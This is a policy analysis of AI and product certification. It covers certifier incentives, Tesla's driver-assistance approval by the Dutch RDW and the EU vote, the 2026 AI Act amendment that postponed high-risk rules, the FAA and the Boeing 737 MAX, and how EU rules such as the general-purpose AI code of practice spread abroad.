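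Re-testing works by making leniency risky. If a certifier gains €50,000 in present and future fees by passing an unsafe system, and an authority re-tests one system in five, the certifier loses on average only if the penalty exceeds €250,000. If the authority re-tests one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed €5 million. Under Gujarat's original rules, auditors could lose their licence, but their readings were rarely checked, which helps to explain why the threat achieved so little. The AI Act lets authorities test systems on the market but sets no minimum number of tests for member states to fund.

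Companies may also have easier ways to avoid scrutiny than looking for a lenient certifier. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe tactics that comply with the text of the AI Act but defeat its purpose, such as adding a nominal human reviewer so that a system looks less autonomous, or designing a product to fall into a less regulated category. They found little documentation of such behaviour so far, and rely mostly on examples from other industries. Chrysler, for example, designed one of its 2001 models to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. A hiring-software company might similarly claim the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

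## Tesla's driver-assistance approval in the European Union

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and in city traffic while a human driver watches the road. The Netherlands approved it on 10 April 2026, and EU member states may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to all 27 countries. Tesla chose the authority that examined its system, and other governments have relied heavily on that authority's findings. The case therefore shows how far the 2018 reform of car approval has limited certification shopping. The AI Act's assessment procedures don't apply, because separate law governs vehicles.

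### The exemption for new technology

EU rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways, so Tesla could not get an ordinary approval for a system that also works in towns. It applied instead under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers new technologies that conflict with existing vehicle rules. The maker has to explain the conflict, describe the risks, and present test results proving that its technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

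An ordinary approval is valid across the EU at once, but an Article 39 approval is provisional and valid only in the country that grants it until the European Commission authorises it with the backing of the member states. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Ford had already used this route for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

The maker chooses which national authority to approach, but Article 23, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), allows it to submit only one application, in one member state. If that authority refuses, or if the maker withdraws the application, it may not apply for the same type in another country. The authority must also reject a renamed or slightly modified version of the same type. These rules close a gap that the diesel inquiry had exposed, but the ban on second attempts makes the maker's first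 choice of authority more important.

### What the Dutch authority tested

Tesla demonstrated the system to regulators in almost every EU country. According to ArenaEV, it planned to win an exemption in one country and have the others follow quickly. In November 2025, Tesla announced that RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026. InsideEVs' *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say Nope* reports that RDW denied this and had only agreed on a date for Tesla to demonstrate that the system was safe.

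RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. Its own experts checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the figures. RDW credits the system's safety largely to its strict monitoring of the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and the system warns inattentive drivers and eventually stops them from using it for a time.

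In April RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe". It has published no results to support either statement. It made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly. By June nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents", a term it does not define in its explanation.

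That record is encouraging, but it covers too little driving to show how often the worst crashes happen. If an event has not happened in 24 million kilometres, its true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, the usual 95 per cent upper limit. Drivers in western Europe have fatal crashes far less often than that, so the system could be considerably more dangerous than a human driver and still have a clean record by June.

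### How Tesla dealt with its examiner

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the emails with RDW, the Dutch regulator. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that Tesla's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. The following April, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work and said it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account of every employee's time. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort.

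RDW made other concessions. When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely instead of sending an inspector. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". The reply is worrying because an update can change the behavior of every car that receives it.

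*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, reports that five experts on automated-vehicle regulation read the exchanges and questioned RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of assessment and does not compromise its independence. Some contact is necessary, since an authority can't test a new system without the maker's help. The emails show that Tesla tried to reduce the scrutiny and that RDW made some concessions, but they don't show that RDW missed a fault as a result.

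Tesla also sent regulators its own safety study, which compared cars using the system with ordinary Teslas in Europe. Professional drivers drove the first group and ordinary owners drove the second. The first group had not driven far enough to compare crashes, so Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, honking and failure to signal. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's published statistics. But if trained drivers also drove the test cars in RDW's own comparison, their training, rather than the system, could explain its result.

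### Two ways out of the Netherlands

Other countries need only inform RDW in writing to accept the provisional Dutch approval. Lithuania and Estonia had done so by May, and Greece was preparing a law to the same effect, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group. Emails in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) show that Tesla lobbied the Swedish authorities four days after the Dutch decision, before they had seen any documentation.

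The second way is a vote by the member states on EU-wide authorisation in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Approval needs 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Prior (2026), in Foreign Policy Journal, counted 12 states in favour in late November, after Italy's endorsement. France promised on 4 December to vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany had announced its support in October without recognising the Dutch approval itself. If Prior's 12 include neither country, Tesla has 14 states and needs one more to reach 15.

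The population rule gives large countries most of the bargaining power. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's people, so a proposal that both oppose has almost no chance of reaching the required 65 per cent. Most of the countries that recognised the Dutch approval early were small, so Tesla could not win the vote with their support alone.

The committee has put off its decision several times. The agenda for its 6 October meeting gave the subject only 25 minutes and included no vote, according to *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December, and then to 15 December. Its draft agenda is the first to mention a formal vote, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further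 safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi).

A favourable decision would grant approval for at least 36 months, though the Commission could attach restrictions such as a limit on the number of vehicles. Article 40 would also oblige the Commission to start updating the ordinary rules. ETSC argues in its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that this turns a closed committee vote on one product into a major policy decision, with no formal chance for outsiders to comment.

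If the Commission formally refuses, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions that depend on it end six months later. Cars built under the approval before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. By December, a refusal would therefore have taken a feature away from drivers who were already paying for it, which probably made a "no" vote harder to cast than it would have been in April.

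### What other governments and safety groups objected to

Regulators' first impressions were mixed. A Danish official wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, and Finland's transport agency said that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. But a Finnish official was alarmed that Tesla might allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres an hour, and other Nordic regulators asked how the system would handle moose.

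| Objection | Who raised it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system can exceed the speed limit | Sweden, France, ETSC | Tesla cut the maximum margin from 50 to 10 per cent |
| Drivers may stop paying attention | France, Finland, ETSC | Tesla tightened driver monitoring |
| The name suggests a self-driving car | Sweden, Germany | Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving |
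| The safety file is confidential | ETSC, academic experts | No reported change |

Speed was the main obstacle. The original system let the driver set a speed up to 50 per cent above the posted limit, or 75 kilometres an hour on a street with a limit of 50. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 2.25 times the distance to brake from 75 that it needs from 50. With a 10 per cent margin, the top speed on that street is 55, and the braking distance is about 1.2 times that from 50.

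Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September and agreed with the company on the 10 per cent margin, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. Tesla also offered the new name, because the ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading. In October Bilger said Germany would push for fast EU-wide approval and would look at what it could do alone if that failed.

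The compromise does not resolve all the original objections. A Swedish official wrote in April that regulators should not allow the system to speed at all, and ETSC (2026) asked governments in September to reject two of its speed functions because they broke UN and EU rules. The smaller margin also works only if the car reads the speed limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misread limits, so a car that mistakes a 50 km/h zone for a 70 km/h zone could still drive at 77 km/h.

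France's position changed the most. In July its transport minister refused to approve the system in its existing form, citing speeding and weak driver monitoring. France announced its own tests in September, and in December, after Tesla had made changes on both points, it promised to vote yes. It also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

Doubts about driver attention had grown in September, when a US congressman asked the federal road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring worked (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). American evidence doesn't apply directly to European cars, which RDW says run different software. But outsiders can't judge how much the difference matters while the European test results are secret.

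Tesla insisted on that secrecy from the start. In April 2025 it wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document, and said it could provide no more information until RDW settled the matter, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has a duty to protect manufacturers' information. That duty may justify withholding software designs, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of times the car failed a test. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep details of the tests and the system's performance secret.

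### No evidence of a trade bargain

No published evidence shows that trade or investment interests changed any government's position on Tesla. The company had a commercial interest in approval, since its European sales fell 27 per cent in 2025 and it charges a monthly fee for the system. It lobbied regulators directly, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, urged customers to do the same. Regulators complained about the many emails that followed, and a Tesla manager apologised to one regulator. This pressure came from a company, whereas in the dispute over Gulfstream's jets the American president threatened Canada.

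Germany has industrial reasons to support Tesla, which has a factory near Berlin, and to oppose it, since German carmakers compete with it. The terms Germany obtained match the safety objections that other countries had raised. The United States pressed the EU on trade in August 2026, but CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) describes a demand about companies' responsibility for their supply chains, not about cars. Private bargaining might leave no public trace, so the lack of evidence does not rule it out.

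### Did Tesla shop for a certifier?

Tesla was free to choose a lenient authority, but no published evidence shows that it chose RDW for that reason. RDW took more than 18 months and publicly contradicted Tesla about the timetable, which suggests that it did not simply grant approval on request. But it approved a system whose speed margin and driver monitoring Germany and France later found unacceptable, so it was more lenient than they were, at least on those points.

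RDW made concessions even though the ban on second applications should have strengthened its position by preventing Tesla from withdrawing and taking the same system to another country. One possible reason is that RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year, and the ban does not stop manufacturers that find it difficult to work with from taking their next product elsewhere. The applicant also still pays for the review, so Tesla could cite the cost to argue for less work.

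The committee vote was the more effective safeguard. Under an ordinary approval, the Dutch decision would have opened every national market to the system in April, with the 50 per cent margin and the old name unchanged. Tesla needed the votes of large countries, so those countries could demand changes that RDW had not.

But the other governments mostly changed features that anyone could see, such as the name and the speed setting. It is much harder to find out how often the system misses a cyclist, and most of them relied on the Dutch tests for that. If RDW overlooked such a fault, 26 governments reading the same file would probably overlook it too. France's decision to run its own tests was a better check than another vote on RDW's evidence. Publishing both sets of results would let outside researchers look for faults that the two authorities missed.

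## How competitiveness goals delay or lower safety requirements

A government can help its industry by relaxing safety requirements for every seller, foreign or domestic. Other governments rarely object, because their exporters benefit too. The EU relaxed its requirements in 2026, when it amended the AI Act before the rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. The amendment, which supporters called simplification and critics called deregulation, combines several kinds of change that affect safety differently.

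Suppose a law requires that, from next January, kettle handles get no hotter than 50°C and an independent laboratory checks this. Legislators could reduce the burden on kettle makers in four ways.

| Kind of change | Kettle example | Who loses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Later start | The limit applies a year later | Everyone who buys a hot-handled kettle in that year |
| Narrower scope | Travel kettles are exempt | Owners of travel kettles, permanently |
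| Weaker requirement | The limit rises to 60°C | All buyers, permanently |
| Softer check | Makers measure the handle themselves | Buyers from careless or dishonest makers |

Delaying a safety requirement is usually easier to defend than lowering it, because the requirement itself doesn't change. A delay can still do lasting harm if models launched before the new date remain exempt afterwards.

### Why the AI standards were late

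The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, for standards on ten subjects ranging from data quality to cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed that deadline too.

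The committee gave its reasons in the General Secretariat of the Council's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national governments. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts had never drafted one, and participants from more than 20 countries had to agree. The committee also could not simply copy international standards, because the Commission accepted only those that fitted the Act's purpose and approach. The slides projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, although the high-risk rules were due to start that August.

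In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. This saves time, but a flaw raised in the consultation could remain in a standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity.

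In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, a standard on providers' quality management systems and the first to support the Act. The European Parliament's research service dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October and describes the rest as still under development. EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects and does not specify an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool. Larger counts of published standards include other kinds of document. For example, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the same committee, including a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

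On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how standards bodies develop the EU's AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How the postponement came about

Late standards gave the EU a practical reason to postpone the rules, and concern about competitiveness added political pressure. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticised the burden that the AI Act and data protection law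 placed on developers. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The United States was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules at the time.

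The Commission proposed to start the rules six months after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. This would have rewarded companies for delay, because they help to write the standards and each extra month in the committee could have given them another month without the rules. Parliament and the member states instead made the two latest dates the fixed start dates.

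Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disputes over which regulated products the Act should cover delayed the deal, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for hiring tools were originally due to start six days after that. Companies that prepared on time therefore spent money earlier than competitors that bet on a postponement, and as a result companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

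### What the amendment changed

The table sorts the main changes in Regulation 2026/1744.

| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| Rules for hiring tools and other listed uses start 16 months later | Later start |
| Rules for AI in regulated products start 12 months later | Later start |
| Generative AI already on sale gets four more months to mark its output as AI-made | Later start |
| AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone | Narrower scope |
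| Companies must support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring it | Weaker requirement |
| More small firms may simplify parts of their quality management | Weaker requirement, in part |
| Mid-sized firms may submit a simplified technical file and face lower maximum fines | Softer check |
| Providers of exempt systems submit a shorter database entry | Softer check |
| Machinery moves to its own safety law | Depends on rules the Commission has yet to write |
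| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Stricter |

None of these changes lowers the accuracy, robustness or human oversight that a hiring tool must eventually have. The amendment mainly delays these requirements for the tools that most affect job applicants.

The delay nevertheless creates permanent exemptions. Tools already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also exempts every tool launched in the extra 16 months. The European Parliament and Council clarified that one unit on sale by then is enough to exempt a tool. A provider could sell one copy in November 2027 and then sell the same version to thousands of employers without assessing it. Few providers will want to leave their software unchanged for long in such a fast-moving field, so the exemption's importance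 depends on how strictly authorities define a significant change.

The change to the machinery rules is the hardest to classify. The Commission must add AI requirements to these rules, and those requirements must reflect the AI Act's own on matters such as data, testing, quality management and incident reports. Machinery law already requires an outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. A robot maker may therefore face much the same requirements with less paperwork. But the list of provisions the Commission must carry over omits the AI Act's duties for businesses that use high-risk systems, so workers near an AI-controlled press would have to rely on workplace safety law for that part of their protection.

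Medical devices stay under the AI Act, although the Commission had separately proposed in December 2025 to move them out as well. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may stop applying the duplicate requirement in those cases. If it judges equivalence carefully, manufacturers save money and patients lose no protection, but a loose judgment would weaken a requirement through a technical decision that few people follow.

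For most breaches, the Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face whichever is lower, and the amendment extends this to mid-sized firms, which have up to 749 employees. For a mid-sized firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the same requirement falls from €15 million to €3 million.

The new bans, by contrast, tighten the rules, and have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems intended to make such material, and general image generators that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it.

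### Sensible postponement or retreat from safety

Supporters of the delay argue that the original dates had become unworkable. Without standards, each provider would have had to decide alone what error rate was acceptable, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would judge those decisions. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much harm the rules prevent. Suppose they prevent €10 million of harm a year and cost companies €6 million a year with standards, but €12 million without them. Applying the rules before the standards exist would then lose €2 million a year. If the rules prevent €20 million of harm a year, starting early would gain €8 million a year, and a 16-month delay would give up nearly €11 million. Nobody has measured how much harm the Act would prevent, so neither side can show which case applies.

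Critics see the changes as a concession to industry. In November 2025 a coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the whole omnibus package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The critics' strongest evidence is that several changes, such as those to staff training and to fines for mid-sized companies, have nothing to do with late standards. The Act also lets providers comply without standards, and the Commission could have written common specifications instead.

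The EU's data protection authorities took a position between the two. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they supported simpler procedures but worried about postponing core protections while AI was changing so quickly. They suggested keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. This is a good objection to the delay as a whole, because a provider does not need a harmonised standard to tell employers where its tool is likely to fail. The authorities also opposed the Commission's plans to stop registering exempt systems, end companies' AI literacy duty and loosen the conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias. Legislators restored the registration and the strict conditions and kept a weaker literacy duty, so the final law is more protective than the proposal. This counts against the view that industry simply got what it wanted.

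The length of the delay also supports the practical reading of the main postponement. The original plan gave companies about 15 months between the standards deadline of April 2025 and the start of the rules for hiring tools. To have 15 months before the new start date of December 2027, they would have needed the full set of standards by September 2026, when only EN 18286 was out. The delay is therefore no longer than the late standards can explain. The changes to literacy, fines and machinery fit the competitiveness reading better.

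Later events will be more informative than either side's statements. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be strong evidence that the standards were a pretext for the first. So would a failure to staff national authorities during the extra time. Researchers could also count the tools providers launch in the 16-month window and check how many remain unassessed in 2030. Minutes of the negotiations would help too, as they did in the diesel inquiry.

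### The aviation regulator that had to promote flying

A government that wants both safety and growth often makes one agency responsible for both. Even honest officials there can favour the industry, because delays draw complaints much sooner than missed faults do. An agency that balances the two goals case by case will therefore tend to compromise on safety.

From 1958, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a dual mandate to promote aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of having been too lenient with a fast-growing airline. Later that year, Congress removed promotion from the agency's mission and made safety its highest priority.

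In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had developed it quickly to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. American law allows this delegation because the agency could not hire enough engineers to check everything itself. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 in Boeing's authorised unit. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not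 known of the change.

The official reviews disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced.

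The FAA no longer had a formal duty to promote aviation when it certified the 737 MAX, so the crashes are weak evidence about the effects of that duty. They do show that removing it was not enough to prevent them. The agency still depended on Boeing for information, and politicians still wanted faster approvals. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, Congress told the FAA to set targets for making full use of its power to delegate certification work to manufacturers.

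Congress changed direction in December 2020 with a law that required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, gave those employees direct access to FAA advisers, and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Under the law, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must examine new and unusual safety features itself before it can delegate work on them. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025.

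### How well the comparison fits AI regulators

The AI Office also both supports AI companies and enforces the rules against them. The 2026 amendment lets it run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop and test systems before sale. One legal purpose of sandboxes is to speed up access to the market. The office can later investigate and fine the companies it helped, and it is responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work in November 2026.

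Combining the jobs has an advantage, because officials who watch a company test its system learn things that aren't in any technical file. But they may also come to see the system as partly their own success. The AI Office has less reason than the FAA to protect the largest companies it supervises, because Boeing was America's only maker of large airliners, while most leading AI developers in the EU market are American. In November 2026 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. A case against a European developer that the Commission hopes will catch up with those two companies would be a better test of its independence.

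The Act is more permissive about self-assessment than American aviation law was. Boeing's authorised employees worked under a regulator that had to approve the aircraft before anyone could fly in it, whereas the provider of a hiring tool needs no such approval. Frontier models raise a similar problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties for these models rest on developers' own statements, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements.

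Aviation has much better ways of discovering its mistakes than AI does. A crash is public, investigators recover the flight recorders, and an independent body publishes the cause. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, each applicant sees only their own rejection. Regulators can't rely on accidents to reveal weak checks on this kind of AI, so they need to test the systems themselves.

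The amendment provides some protection if the AI Office is reluctant to act. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months and explain any refusal. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and on commitments that companies offer to settle a case. But if it decides not to open a case, the law requires it to give its reasons only to the authority that asked, so the public may never learn them.

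## How certification rules spread to other countries

The EU wanted the AI Act to shape rules beyond its own market. When member governments adopted it in 2024, the Council of the EU said the law could set a global standard, according to Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). Scholars call the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules everywhere, and de jure when other governments enact similar laws. It is commercially attractive to Europe because European firms that have already adapted to a rule gain an advantage when their foreign competitors have to adapt too.

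### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the effect and set out the theory in a 2020 book. She argued that EU rules often spread without the EU persuading or threatening anyone. Foreign companies adapt to the rules to keep their European customers, find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, and then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors at home. The table compares AI certification with her five conditions, as given in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada 2025).

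| Condition | Does AI certification meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to give up | Mostly; the EU has about 450 million consumers |
| Regulators can write and enforce the rules | Partly; most of the AI standards are still missing |
| The rules are strict enough to satisfy other countries too | Doubtful |
| Companies cannot escape the rules by moving | Yes; the Act covers any provider that sells in the EU |
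| Making a separate version for the EU is costly | Depends on the product |

The EU's capacity to enforce its AI rules is growing. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce those developers' duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the office faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called its first enforcement test. But the rules for these models don't require certification. The AI Act's certification rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet.

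Almada doubts that the Act always meets the condition on strictness, because the EU has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights and other countries might pass stricter laws. A hiring tool could satisfy the Act and still break an American state's discrimination law. Its developer would then have to meet both sets of rules, and complying with the Act would save it much less.

Bradford also tends to interpret compliance abroad as approval of European values. Mei and Broyde (2025) reject this interpretation in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*. They point out that Meta and Google changed their products to avoid large fines, which does not mean the companies endorse the rules. If Mei and Broyde are right, companies will stop applying EU rules abroad as soon as doing so is no longer profitable.

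### One version or two

A company that already complies in the EU will apply the same rules elsewhere if

A < S

where A is the added cost of following the rules outside the EU and S is the cost of keeping a separate version. A includes delayed launches and lost sales as well as testing, minus anything the company gains from customers who trust it more. S includes a second design, a second set of tests and the risk of shipping the wrong version. The sums below are invented to show how the comparison works.

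| Product and requirement | A | S | Where the company applies the EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools built for each client: full testing | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | EU only |
| The same tools: automatic logs | €5,000 | €20,000 | Everywhere |
| Medical scanner with built-in AI: design changes | €600,000 | €2,000,000 | Everywhere |
| Frontier model: safety tests before release | Almost nothing | €1,000,000 | Everywhere |
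| Frontier model: full documentation for customers | €3,000,000 | €50,000 | EU only |

The hiring-tool case follows an argument that Alex Engler made before the Act became law, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. A developer that screens CVs for many employers already builds a separate model for each language, region or type of job. If 50 of its models serve employers outside the EU and full testing costs €20,000 per model, extending the tests to them costs €1 million. Leaving them out costs little because the models are already separate. Once the developer has written the code for logging, however, it can switch it on everywhere. The company therefore decides rule by rule, and the expensive protections are the least likely to spread.

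Engler contrasts this with LinkedIn, whose recommendation systems learn from a single worldwide network of users. Separating its European part would be hard and would make the product worse, so S is very high and LinkedIn would probably change its systems for everyone. Staff-management programs that a multinational uses in all its offices fall between these cases. Engler thinks their vendors might comply everywhere or charge more for use in the EU.

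For the scanner, S is high because a second version needs a second production line. A is higher than it first appears, because a design change made for Europe may need new approval from the American regulator. In the example, the new parts cost €100,000 and the American approval costs €500,000, but a single version is still much cheaper.

Frontier models are the most disputed case. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out both positions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. On one view, developers can easily limit compliance to Europe by selling the same model everywhere and giving only European customers the full documentation. On the other, the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Each view is right about a different kind of requirement. Tests done for Europe also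 cover the same model when it is sold in Brazil, at almost no extra cost. Documents are easy to withhold, and developers have a reason to do so because sharing them could help competitors or people who want to sue.

The inequality assumes that the company stays in the EU, but a company can also launch there late or not at all. Meta withheld a model from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Even when a company applies EU rules everywhere, other countries get the product's design without the EU's oversight. A Brazilian hospital may get a scanner with the same logs and warnings as a German one, but European authorities don't monitor how it performs in Brazil.

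### Who signed the code of practice

General-purpose models carry no CE mark, so the closest thing they have to a conformity procedure is the code of practice the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

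The first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories, as Kroet reported. By September 2026 the official list had 21, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight are American. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not on the list either. The Act's duties apply to every developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signed.

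The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could refuse, although the promise of lighter treatment put some pressure on the others. Schwab and colleagues report that the 2026 amendment has since removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU, so the code's detailed safety measures bind only the companies that signed.

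### Whether practice changed outside Europe

The evidence that the EU AI Act's GPAI Code changed what companies do outside the EU is weak. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the code existed, and its drafters could draw on them. An account of how existing work fits the code doesn't show what the company would have skipped without it.

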